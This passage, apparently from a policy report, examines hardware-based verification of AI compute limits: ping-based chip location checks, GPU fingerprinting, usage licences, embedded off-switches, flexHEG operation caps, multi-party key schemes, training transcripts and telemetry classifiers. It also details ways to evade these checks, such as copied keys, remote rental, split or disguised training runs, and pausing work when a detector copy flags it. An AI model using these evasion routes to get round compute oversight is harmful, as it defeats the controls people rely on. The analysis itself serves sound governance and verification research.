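The obvious remedy is to put landmarks in China, but Brass and Aarne worry that Chinese agents could compromise them. They cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. The algorithm the outline favours tolerates some compromised landmarks. Still, each party to a treaty would presumably want its own servers on the other's territory, sealed or guarded, and the host would have to agree.

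Some cheaper evidence can supplement the distance bounds. A stationary chip's reply time should be fairly stable, so a sudden change suggests that somebody may have moved the chip, though the data centre may only have changed its network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests setting a computing puzzle so large that only many chips in one place could finish it in time, or having chips verify one another's identities directly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a description of neighbouring systems that constantly confirm each other's presence, so a smuggler would have to move them all together. These techniques show that chips are together, but not where they are. If they worked reliably, the verifier would need to locate only one chip in each group.

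### The alternatives

CSET judges location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, an outsider should be able to confirm the result, it should be precise enough for the purpose, it should be hard for the owner to fake, and the verifier should be able to repeat the check. The table applies these criteria to five methods.

| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
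|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Signature ties the reply to a registered key | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Good while the key stays secret | Automatic |
| Satellite positioning | Verifier relies on the owner's equipment | Metres outdoors, poor inside a data centre | Cheap to falsify | Automatic |
| Physical inspection | Inspector sees the chip | Exact building | Good with full access | Slow and labour-intensive |
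| Video inspection | Inspector sees what the owner films | Depends on what the film shows | Owner controls the camera | Easy |
| Owner's certificate | Needs another method to confirm it | Exact on paper | Depends on the owner's honesty | Easy |

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. All the other methods CSET reviewed were too insecure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

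Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres, but ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted and can be faked. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a device to do this for about $200. Other researchers used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. The signals also penetrate the walls of a data centre poorly. The later outline suggests that Europe's Galileo satellites, which can authenticate their signals, could help at sites close to a border, though owners would have to install antennas.

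Physical inspection gives the best evidence. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls it effective but labour-intensive. The report suggests that private auditors could help if the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau accredited them, but no accreditation system exists. An inspector could make a video call instead of travelling, but would have to trust that the owner was filming the right chip in the right building.

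A certificate from the owner is the cheapest evidence of a chip's location and the weakest. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists export certificates among the mechanisms that the Chip Security Act might lead to. Certificates prove little by themselves, and the Brookings commentator's complaint about self-certification applies fully to them. But they make a named person responsible for a false statement, which probably matters more to a publicly traded company than to a smuggler's front company.

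### What CSET recommends and what it would cost

CSET recommends a centralised system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is a strong result for export control, though it comes from a model. An inspector would often still have to visit the site before anyone could act on a suspicious ping.

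Brass and Aarne estimate that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They expect several dozen landmarks to be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty landmarks would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. CSET's range is 39 to 500 landmarks, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis from another Washington think tank. At the same prices, 500 landmarks would cost roughly $4 million to $11 million over three years, about as much as 10 to 30 AI servers.

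These sums leave out staff, inspections and changes to the chips' firmware, which together probably make up most of the cost. CSET calls the total cost "feasible but non-trivial".

To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. A chip designer, for example, might lose a large customer by reporting that chips had gone missing. Under CSET's proposal, companies could choose their own methods at first, and the bureau could require particular ones after a testing period. Under a treaty, the landmarks would need a joint operator or two parallel ones, as the registry would.

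CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that reduce the checks' net value and that earlier discussions neglected. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

A chip could sign its replies in ordinary software, firmware or dedicated hardware. Software is cheap but the least secure option, and dedicated hardware is the most secure but can't be added to chips already in use. R Street Institute reports that CSET settled on firmware as a compromise. The firmware would use the chip's trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner, but some export-controlled chips don't have one.

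Brass and Aarne are more optimistic, but they assume a limited kind of adversary. They compare location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though determined senders get past it, and they expect the checks to deter companies that fear being caught. They treat the harder cases of treaty verification separately. In those cases the adversary has large resources and doesn't mind being discovered, and the security would have to be provable. A government secretly breaking a moratorium would probably mind being discovered, at least until its model was finished, but it would have large resources.

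### How a check can fail

If an owner has copied a chip's key to another computer and both machines answer, the verifier may notice replies from two places too far apart for a single chip. If only the other computer answers, the chip appears to be where it should be, and repeated pings won't reveal the deception. An inspector who looks for the chip in person will discover it, so a verifier would need to visit some sites at random, including those with perfect records.

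A missing reply is more common and harder to interpret. The chip may be in storage, under repair, in a secure facility with no internet connection, or in a hidden cluster, and the missing reply looks the same in every case. If only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power failed to reply at any time, that would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, well above the 29,000 that a hidden training run would need.

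The length of a chip's silence helps to separate the cases. A chip that has been moved to a secret site must stay silent for as long as it is there, unless somebody has copied its key. A verifier could therefore tolerate gaps of a day or two and investigate those that last for weeks. The later outline would also make owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, so a long silence without a report would be suspicious. None of this helps with smuggled chips that nobody ever enrolled, because a landmark can only check chips that connect to it.

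Remote rental defeats the purpose of an export control without interfering with the location check. A chip in Johor can belong to its registered owner, answer every ping within 3 milliseconds and still be used all year by a developer in China. The outline excludes this case, along with chips that a restricted country makes for itself. Evidence of rental is in the cloud company's customer records, its bills and perhaps its network traffic. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, reports that the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing, but a location check would not show whether anyone was obeying the rule.

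The customer's nationality matters less for a moratorium than for export controls, but chips made in China matter more. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that American sales of H200s do not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware. A network that could locate only American-designed chips would miss Chinese-designed ones, unless an agreement required Chinese designers to add the same location function.

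### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to recognise a chip without relying on a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip, and the program records it as the chip's fingerprint.

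If a chip had only one fixed fingerprint, its owner could record it, move the chip and send the recording. Tee and Happel therefore start the program with a number called a seed, which determines which parts of each unit compete and how long they wait. Every seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The verifier would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold, and later use each seed only once.

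They tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

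This is a promising result for a first test, but the method is much too slow to time a signal. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in running time would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to more than 4,000 km. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could use the time saved to hide a similar distance. The verifier could time a quick signed reply and request the fingerprint separately, but then the two answers might come from different places.

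Scale is another open question. Telling millions of chips apart is far harder than telling 24 apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip to do it. Registering a chip for five years of weekly checks would require 260 seeds. Running each seed eight times would occupy the chip for about an hour and 40 minutes, which is probably manageable at a factory.

Nobody yet knows whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature. Nor has anyone shown that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated all the known ones would still fear being caught by a new one. For now, the method would be most useful to an inspector standing beside a server who wants to check whether the chip inside is the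 registered one, because timing would not matter there.

### Whether it can work at scale

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". Chips sit inside devices, which sit inside servers, often in opaque facilities with several layers of ownership and management. A chip's location means little without that context.

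Supporters reply that the checks need no new tracking device. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that landmarks in data centres around the world could be used to locate chips without GPS. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that advanced chips can already attest to their identity, and that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s.

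Nvidia itself has weakened the case that location checks are impossible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the company says its GPUs can already gather the relevant data. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes a monitoring service that Nvidia is building for data-centre operators. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could locate its chips (Vlachakis 2026, *NVIDIA*, on the Greek site Techblog). Foster's secondhand account is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Nvidia's public statements.

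Ordinary servers can handle the message traffic. If 50 million chips each sent 20 timed replies a week to each of five landmarks, the network would receive about 8,300 replies a second. Spread across 100 landmarks, that is about 83 a second for each.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If one check in a thousand wrongly flagged a chip, the verifier would have 50,000 false leads a week. Many would come from the same few sites, because a network fault can affect every chip in a data centre, and repeating the measurements would remove others. Even so, a system that works well in a demonstration with a few chips might overwhelm its inspectors at full scale. The critics are right that scale is the hard part, although following up the results is harder than collecting them.

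R Street Institute argues that adding a network path to the trusted execution environment would defeat its purpose of protecting data, and that the landmarks would give attackers another target. The first point seems too strong, since the server's ordinary processor can handle the network and pass the protected area only a number to sign. The Decoder also cites software experts, quoted by Reuters, who said that location checks need not compromise a chip's security. But a mistake in new firmware could affect every chip that runs it, including chips that process medical or military data, so the firmware would need thorough independent testing before anyone made it compulsory.

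### What a location does not show

A location check can't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model, because the chip returns the same signed reply whatever it is computing. If 29,000 chips in a registered data centre in Johor began a forbidden run, they would all still be at their declared address, and the landmarks would record nothing unusual.

Scher and Thiergart note that strong flexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because a chip that reliably applied the rules could do so anywhere. Until such chips exist, a verifier who knows where a chip is still needs a way to restrict what the chip computes or check what it has computed.

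## Limiting what a chip can do

A chip's hardware could require a signed permission before the chip runs or limit how many other chips it can exchange data with. A second processor beside the chip could apply more detailed rules. A permission requirement is the simplest of these to build, but a chip that only counts its own computations can't distinguish a forbidden training run from heavy chatbot use.

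### Usage licences

Under the CNAS proposal, the manufacturer or a regulator would issue renewable licences for chips. A security module would block any chip whose licence had run out, much as some software stops working when its product key expires. Intel already requires customers to buy licences for certain features of its processors, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the procedure. The regulator writes a file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the basic ticks that pace a processor's work), and signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware checks that the signature is genuine, that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It permanently records the number, so that the owner can't use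 the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow hours of use. A chip could also meter its multiplications, energy use or data sent to memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that metering several quantities would make tampering harder.

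Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use them up in about 6.4 days. If its peak speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, it could perform at most 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, or 2.2 × 10^20 at 40% utilisation.

To limit a training run, the regulator has to add up the allowances of all the chips that might be taking part:

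maximum computation = chips × licences per chip × cycles per licence × peak FLOP per cycle

For a cluster of 29,000 chips, one licence per chip allows up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Six rounds of licences last 39 days and allow just under 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator could grant them without asking how the chips had been used. It would need to know before granting a seventh. At 40% utilisation, the owner would have performed only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by then, so honest owners would face questions long before they reached the limit.

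This sum is much less useful for companies that mostly run models for customers. A cloud company with 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks, during its second round, without training anything. Refusing such companies would shut down the everyday AI services that a moratorium is supposed to spare. The regulator would need another way to find out that their work was not training.

Licences would otherwise be a fairly small burden on lawful users. Petrie expects occasional reporting, most of it automated, and an owner can carry licences by hand into a data centre with no internet connection. In the simplest design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off, so owners would need spare licences for restarts. The chip may also have only enough secure storage to record tens or hundreds of used licences. If it could record 100, each licence would have to last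 at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

Long licences weaken a moratorium, however. If governments agreed on a halt the day after everyone had renewed for three months, 29,000 chips could complete about 90% of a 10^26 FLOP run before their licences expired. With licences of 6.4 days, they could complete only about 6%. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie therefore suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

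### Off-switches

A regulator can switch off a chip by not renewing its licence. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), this is the only reliable way to do so remotely, because an owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop.

Off-switches would help with chips that a registry has lost track of. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that a government could make some of its chips "go missing" and plausibly deny having moved them. If the missing chips need licences to run and nobody issues any, they will soon stop working, wherever they are. But chips that have already been smuggled would keep working unless their owners installed the new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but neither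 is likely to persuade people who buy from smugglers.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also recommend requiring chips to have periodic authorisation, in their case from the compute provider. They present this as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and they don't expect it to be perfectly secure.

An attacker may need to defeat only one check to get around the firmware version. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block performs an essential task, such as certain additions or the routing of data, and has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer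 signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Each operation then uses up some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops performing its task. Owners would struggle to stockpile licences because each one works for only one random number.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Adding 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take only about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

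The main drawback for users is that they would depend on the issuer. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. For a million chips, that is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Automated systems could probably manage this, but the signing keys would be in constant use, and a long enough interruption would stop every chip. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on physical storage devices. The issuer would also need backup copies of the keys in several places, because losing them all would disable the chips permanently. Each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres offline for security.

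Petrie hopes later versions could issue licences for particular models or approved kinds of work. Until then, an off-switch would stop whatever the chip was running, whether a forbidden training run or a hospital's diagnostic model.

### Limits on linking chips

Most people who run models need far fewer connected chips than a large training run does, so a limit on connections would leave many lawful users unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit. In the first, the maker assembles a fixed pod of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In the second, chips check one another's cryptographic identities before they exchange data, and each accepts a limited number of partners. A regulator could raise or lower that number for a particular owner.

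If pods were limited to 1,000 chips each, one pod would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But 29 pods working together would need only 100 days, so each pod's outside connection must be slow enough to prevent them from combining their computing power.

Pods could cooperate by training copies of the same model on different data and regularly averaging the changes to its weights. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, a pod would have to send 2 terabytes per exchange. If pods had to do this every ten seconds, each would need an outside connection of 1.6 terabits per second, which a regulator could easily forbid.

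Researchers have greatly reduced this requirement. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got comparable results. The same reduction would bring the connection in this example down to 16 gigabits per second, which a large data centre might well need for ordinary purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that limits on linking chips may soon lose much of their effect, and that regulators should use them only alongside limits on total computation. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to be less of a problem for licences, which count a chip's work regardless of where the chips linked to it are.

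This conclusion seems right for loose limits, but regulators could set much tighter ones. If each of a pod's 1,000 chips produced 1,000 words a second, the pod would send out about 50 megabits of text per second. A limit of 1 gigabit per second would leave plenty of room for that text, but each 2-terabyte exchange would take more than four hours. The limit would hurt video services and scientists who run very large simulations. Better training methods could also shrink the exchanges further. Tight limits would probably delay distributed training by some years at most, which may still help a moratorium that is meant to be temporary.

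Fixed pods also make repairs difficult. Owners of large clusters regularly replace failed chips, and somebody would have to authorise every replacement. Limits on linking may also be easier to defeat than licences. Someone evading licences would have to disable the check on every chip, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could carry the averaged changes between pods.

### FlexHEG and its updatable rules

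In a flexHEG, the secure processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. A sealed enclosure around both would respond to tampering by disabling the chip or erasing its keys. David Dalrymple, who devised the concept, imagined chips that enforced agreed rules so reliably that nobody would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect its user's intentions, and nobody could justifiably trust an enclosure that hadn't been widely used. Their revised proposal therefore still needs a registry and occasional inspections.

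*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on the engineering, favours building the guarantee processor into the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. All data would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. The processor could also limit the size of a cluster by giving decryption keys only to approved chips. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power.

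The guarantee processor could be used only to let an owner prove claims about a model, for example that training it took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about it. Or it could block any work that broke a set of rules. The rules would be software, and the guarantee processor would install a new version only if the right parties had signed it. Each version would expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners couldn't avoid a stricter rule by ignoring the update.

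*Technical Options* suggests that users might normally accept an added cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it. Repairs may be a larger burden. Ideally, an operator would never open a sealed enclosure, so one holding several chips would need spares inside. A false tamper alarm could also interrupt a training run or destroy a working chip.

### How a flexHEG would cap a training run

Suppose a rule limits the training of any model to 10^26 FLOP. Every chip in the cluster first restarts with an empty memory. Each chip's guarantee processor then creates a new session number and counts the chip's operations in that session, starting from zero.

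Adding up the FLOP counts of thousands of chips is difficult because the chips constantly pass results back and forth. *Technical Options* gives an example with two chips. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A added that total to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

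To avoid counting an operation more than once, however often chips exchange data, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed. It attaches this log to any data it sends. The receiver adds entries it doesn't have and, where it already has one, keeps the higher number. When chip B's result arrives, chip A's log shows 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B. If chip A performs 500 more, its own entry rises to 2,500 and the total to 3,500.

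In a cluster of 29,000 chips, each log would take up less than a megabyte, compared with the gigabytes the chips normally exchange. A chip's log may be slightly out of date about distant chips, but it includes all the work that could have influenced the data the chip holds. The guarantee processors would stop a run when its total reached the cap of 10^26 FLOP, and would block a chip from combining two models if their joint total exceeded the cap.

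A developer could still try to evade the count by exporting a partly trained model and bringing it back disguised as new training data. *Technical Options* describes two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a statement that it is genuine, or the guarantee processor could accept only data registered some months earlier. With a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in steps of 10^26 would take about 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, as long as the guarantee processor kept a running total.

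These rules would inconvenience honest developers too. News articles or customer records would have to wait three months or pass an audit. Developers could not train a model past the cap, even to fix a safety problem, unless the rules made an exception. Models from before the moratorium would have no log, so the parties would have to agree on a starting count for each. Some of these models, such as Grok 4, are already above 10^26 FLOP.

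### Hard cases

A rule that works for an ordinary training run may fail when a developer splits the run or changes the training method. The table shows how each kind of limit would work in four difficult cases.

| Case | Licences and off-switches | Limits on linking | FlexHEG operation cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run split into parts | Works if one authority adds up all the parts | Weak if the parts exchange little data | Count follows the data, but separate models can escape |
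| Running a model | Treated the same as training | Little effect on small clusters | Rules can exempt approved models |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts all the work | Weak, because sites need to exchange little | May miss discarded attempts |
| More efficient methods | Regulator grants smaller allowances | Regulator permits smaller clusters | Key-holders must sign a lower cap |

A regulator that adds up licences by company would miss a run split among several companies unless it knew which ones were working together. FlexHEGs would catch any split in which the parts later exchange data. They would be less effective against a system of separate expert models, each trained below the cap, with a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model of the same total size, and suggest that regulators look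 for many similar training runs at the same time. A developer could also export several models and merge them on unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues think this would probably help no more than a tenfold increase in computation, so the parties could allow for it by setting a lower cap.

The flexHEG counter rises with every operation, so chips that exchange data while serving customers would eventually reach the cap, even though running a model never changes its weights. Operators could restart the chips and reload the weights with their original log. It would be more convenient for the authorities to sign a list of models that anyone may run without limit.

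That exemption becomes risky with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computation can go into producing the attempts, and this work looks the same as serving customers. A developer could produce attempts under the exemption and then train on them. The guarantee processor would have to count exempt work too, and add it to the total for any training run that used the results.

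Even then, *Technical Options* acknowledges a possible gap for work whose results are never sent on, such as failed attempts. A chip that produced only failures and then restarted would add nothing to the model's total. If attempts made up 80% of the computation and half of that work went uncounted, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a run of about 1.7 × 10^26. The parties could tolerate an error of that size if they set the cap with some margin, but the error would grow if developers learned to discard more. Licences don't have this gap, because they count everything a chip does.

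Spreading the attempts over many sites would also get around most limits on linking. Each site only needs to receive the new weights from time to time and send back its attempts, which for a language model are mostly text.

If better training methods halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold and lower it when a new model matches earlier performance with less computation. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation thresholds without a full parliamentary vote.

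Regulators could lower a licence allowance at the next renewal, but a flexHEG cap changes only when enough key-holders sign. Aarne and Petrie note that if everyone has to agree, the party most tolerant of risk in effect sets the rules. The parties could avoid some disputes over changing the cap by agreeing at the outset that it will fall each year unless they all sign to stop it.

### Who holds the keys

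If a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces relied on chips licensed from abroad, a foreign government could shut down much of its computing, perhaps during an unrelated dispute. This is probably the most serious political objection to off-switches. A promise to use them only against forbidden training would offer little protection in a war.

The usual reply is to require several parties to sign. This helps, but the number of signatures required matters a great deal. If n states hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, any k states can authorise chips to work, and any n − k + 1 can stop them by refusing to sign. With five states and three required signatures, it takes three states to do either.

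When only two states hold keys, there is no compromise between requiring one signature and requiring both. If one is enough, the United States and China can each license their own forbidden training runs. If both are needed, each can shut down the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that nobody could lose their computing unless all of those states agreed. That protects well against coercion, but it would not restrain the states with keys, which are the main parties a moratorium has to bind.

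A better solution is to require signatures only for the work that the moratorium restricts. Petrie and colleagues describe a permanent set of baseline rules that would let small clusters run anything and larger ones run approved models, with or without a current licence. A state that withheld its signature could then stop large training runs but not the computing that hospitals and banks rely on. The parties to a moratorium would already have agreed to stop those runs, so a veto over them would do much less harm.

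Baseline rules would be hard to get right because nobody could reliably change them later. An error in the software might remain for the life of the chip, and a model that seemed safe when the authorities approved it might turn out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect early flexHEGs to lack baseline rules.

Changing the rules raises similar problems. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major state or bloc has to sign a new rule, but a smaller number can extend the existing rules when negotiations fail, so that no single state can threaten to let all the chips lock down. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to a stricter cap and secretly keep the old one in its own data centres. If extensions needed a majority, then in a group of three blocs any two could threaten a lockdown to force concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping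 each party's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

Shared keys would also be of little use if a chip's designer had left a hidden way to stop it. One remedy is for each bloc to supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip working only when their outputs match. This would prevent either bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but either could still stop the chip by making its processor disagree. *Technical Options* suggests three processors that vote, which would help only if the blocs could agree on who should make the third.

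FlexHEGs could also work without giving foreign governments any keys. An owner could make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, which locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period. Other parties can verify the commitment and make matching ones. If each side promised to renew well before its commitment expired, a failure to renew would give the other some warning.

The parties could also use flexHEGs only to prove what their chips had done, and respond to violations by other means. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than binding rules. If one state secretly got around a binding rule, its rivals would still have restricted chips when they discovered the breach, whereas under a verification agreement they could respond at once. For a moratorium led by the United States and China, verification or matching commitments seem more realistic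 than a shared off-switch, although each government would need good reason to trust the other's records.

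## Recording and checking what a chip did

A government that prefers verification to a shared off-switch needs records of what the other side's chips computed, and a way to test those records. These records can come from the chip, its power cable or the network around it. In experiments with one or a few chips, researchers can now tell training from other work quite reliably. Showing that a million chips did only their declared work is much harder, and current methods could still miss a hidden training run.

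### Training transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check large training runs without seeing the models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.)

In this scheme, the chip's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a larger file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The log therefore ties the owner to a particular set of weights without revealing them.

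The developer keeps a training transcript for each run, with the code, the settings, the training data and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. An inspector later picks some chips at random and reads the hashes in their logs. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that contains weights with the same hash.

A matching hash proves that the developer has the right weights, but the transcript's account of how they were trained might still be false. The inspector therefore re-runs some of the stretches between checkpoints on a cluster that both sides trust. If the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to something very close to the next, that stretch is probably genuine. The inspector can then add up the computation in the whole run and compare it with the limit.

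Re-running parts of a training run is feasible but takes considerable computing and storage. If checkpoints divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal stretches, re-running ten stretches takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 29 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, the checkpoints would take up at least 2 petabytes.

A determined developer might forge code and data that reproduce the right weights in a re-run but hide what it really did. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

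Reinforcement learning has exposed another gap since 2023. A model's weights stay the same while it generates attempts at problems, so the log looks like that of a chip serving customers. Inspectors now need to check inference (running models) as well as training. Much recent work also uses devices outside the chip, partly because a treaty partner may not trust the chip's supplier. Shavit's scheme is still a proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, though treaties need them most.

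### How many chips to check

Suppose a violator uses a share f of all the chips that keep logs, and an inspector checks n of them at random. Each check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, so:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of chips are in violation, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. More generally, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the share of chips in violation. The number of checks depends on that share and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A hidden run on 29,000 of a country's million chips would take about 100 checks to find. If the same 29,000 chips were scattered among 50 million, it would take about 5,200.

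The formula assumes that checking a chip used in the forbidden run always reveals the violation. If only half of those chips have a log entry that the inspector would recognise as coming from the run, 300 checks find a 1% violation 78% of the time. A violator gains nothing by using ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time each, because a random log entry is just as likely to come from the forbidden run. If the inspector reads several entries per chip, spreading the work out makes it easier to find.

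The same calculation applies to transcripts. Re-running ten random stretches would have a 97% chance of exposing a transcript that is 30% false, but only about a 10% chance if it is 1% false.

Checking logs can't catch a violator who runs all the forbidden work on chips that keep no log, whether because they are unregistered or because the rules exempt them. In that case f = 0 among the logged chips, and no number of checks will find the work. The inspector also has to choose chips unpredictably, or the violator will keep the forbidden work off the ones due to be checked.

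### Four sources of evidence

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between counting a chip's computation, classifying its work, and proving detailed facts about that work. Inspectors could use four main sources for these tasks.

| Source | What it reveals | What it costs | What secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Kind of work, such as training or inference | Almost no slowdown, but owners must be unable to forge the readings | Timing and level of activity |
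| Attestation from a trusted execution environment | Which software ran | Slower computing and very secure chips | A hash of the software, if the protection holds |
| Recorded network traffic | What entered and left | Gateway devices and a great deal of storage | Hashes, then the full data for any record under challenge |
| Recomputation | Whether declared inputs give the declared outputs | Repeating a sample of the work on a trusted cluster | Model, data and code, inside that cluster |

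Attestation would give the most direct evidence. It would let an owner prove particular facts about a workload without showing anyone the code or data. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's GPUs already support attestation, which could ensure that a chip runs only software both sides have approved. But a signature on a program does not show what the program does, and Baker and colleagues treat working that out as an open problem when the developer has deliberately made the code confusing.

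The overhead is uncertain, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that it can be substantial, particularly when training uses a lot of data. The method also works only if the owner cannot break into the protected area, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state.

### Telling training from other work

Every recent Nvidia GPU has counters for measurements including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then used the readings to build a classifier that separates training from everything else.

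The program was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples the program learned from, it still classified at least 99.4% of that model's undisguised work correctly.

They then spent five rounds trying to evade the program with 20 families of methods for disguising training. It caught an average of 92% of training in families it had not been trained on. It did worst when the evader knew how it worked, catching 43–87%. In one attack, the evader ran a copy of the detector and paused training whenever the copy indicated that training was likely. The most successful of these attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time before the defenders retrained the program on examples of them.

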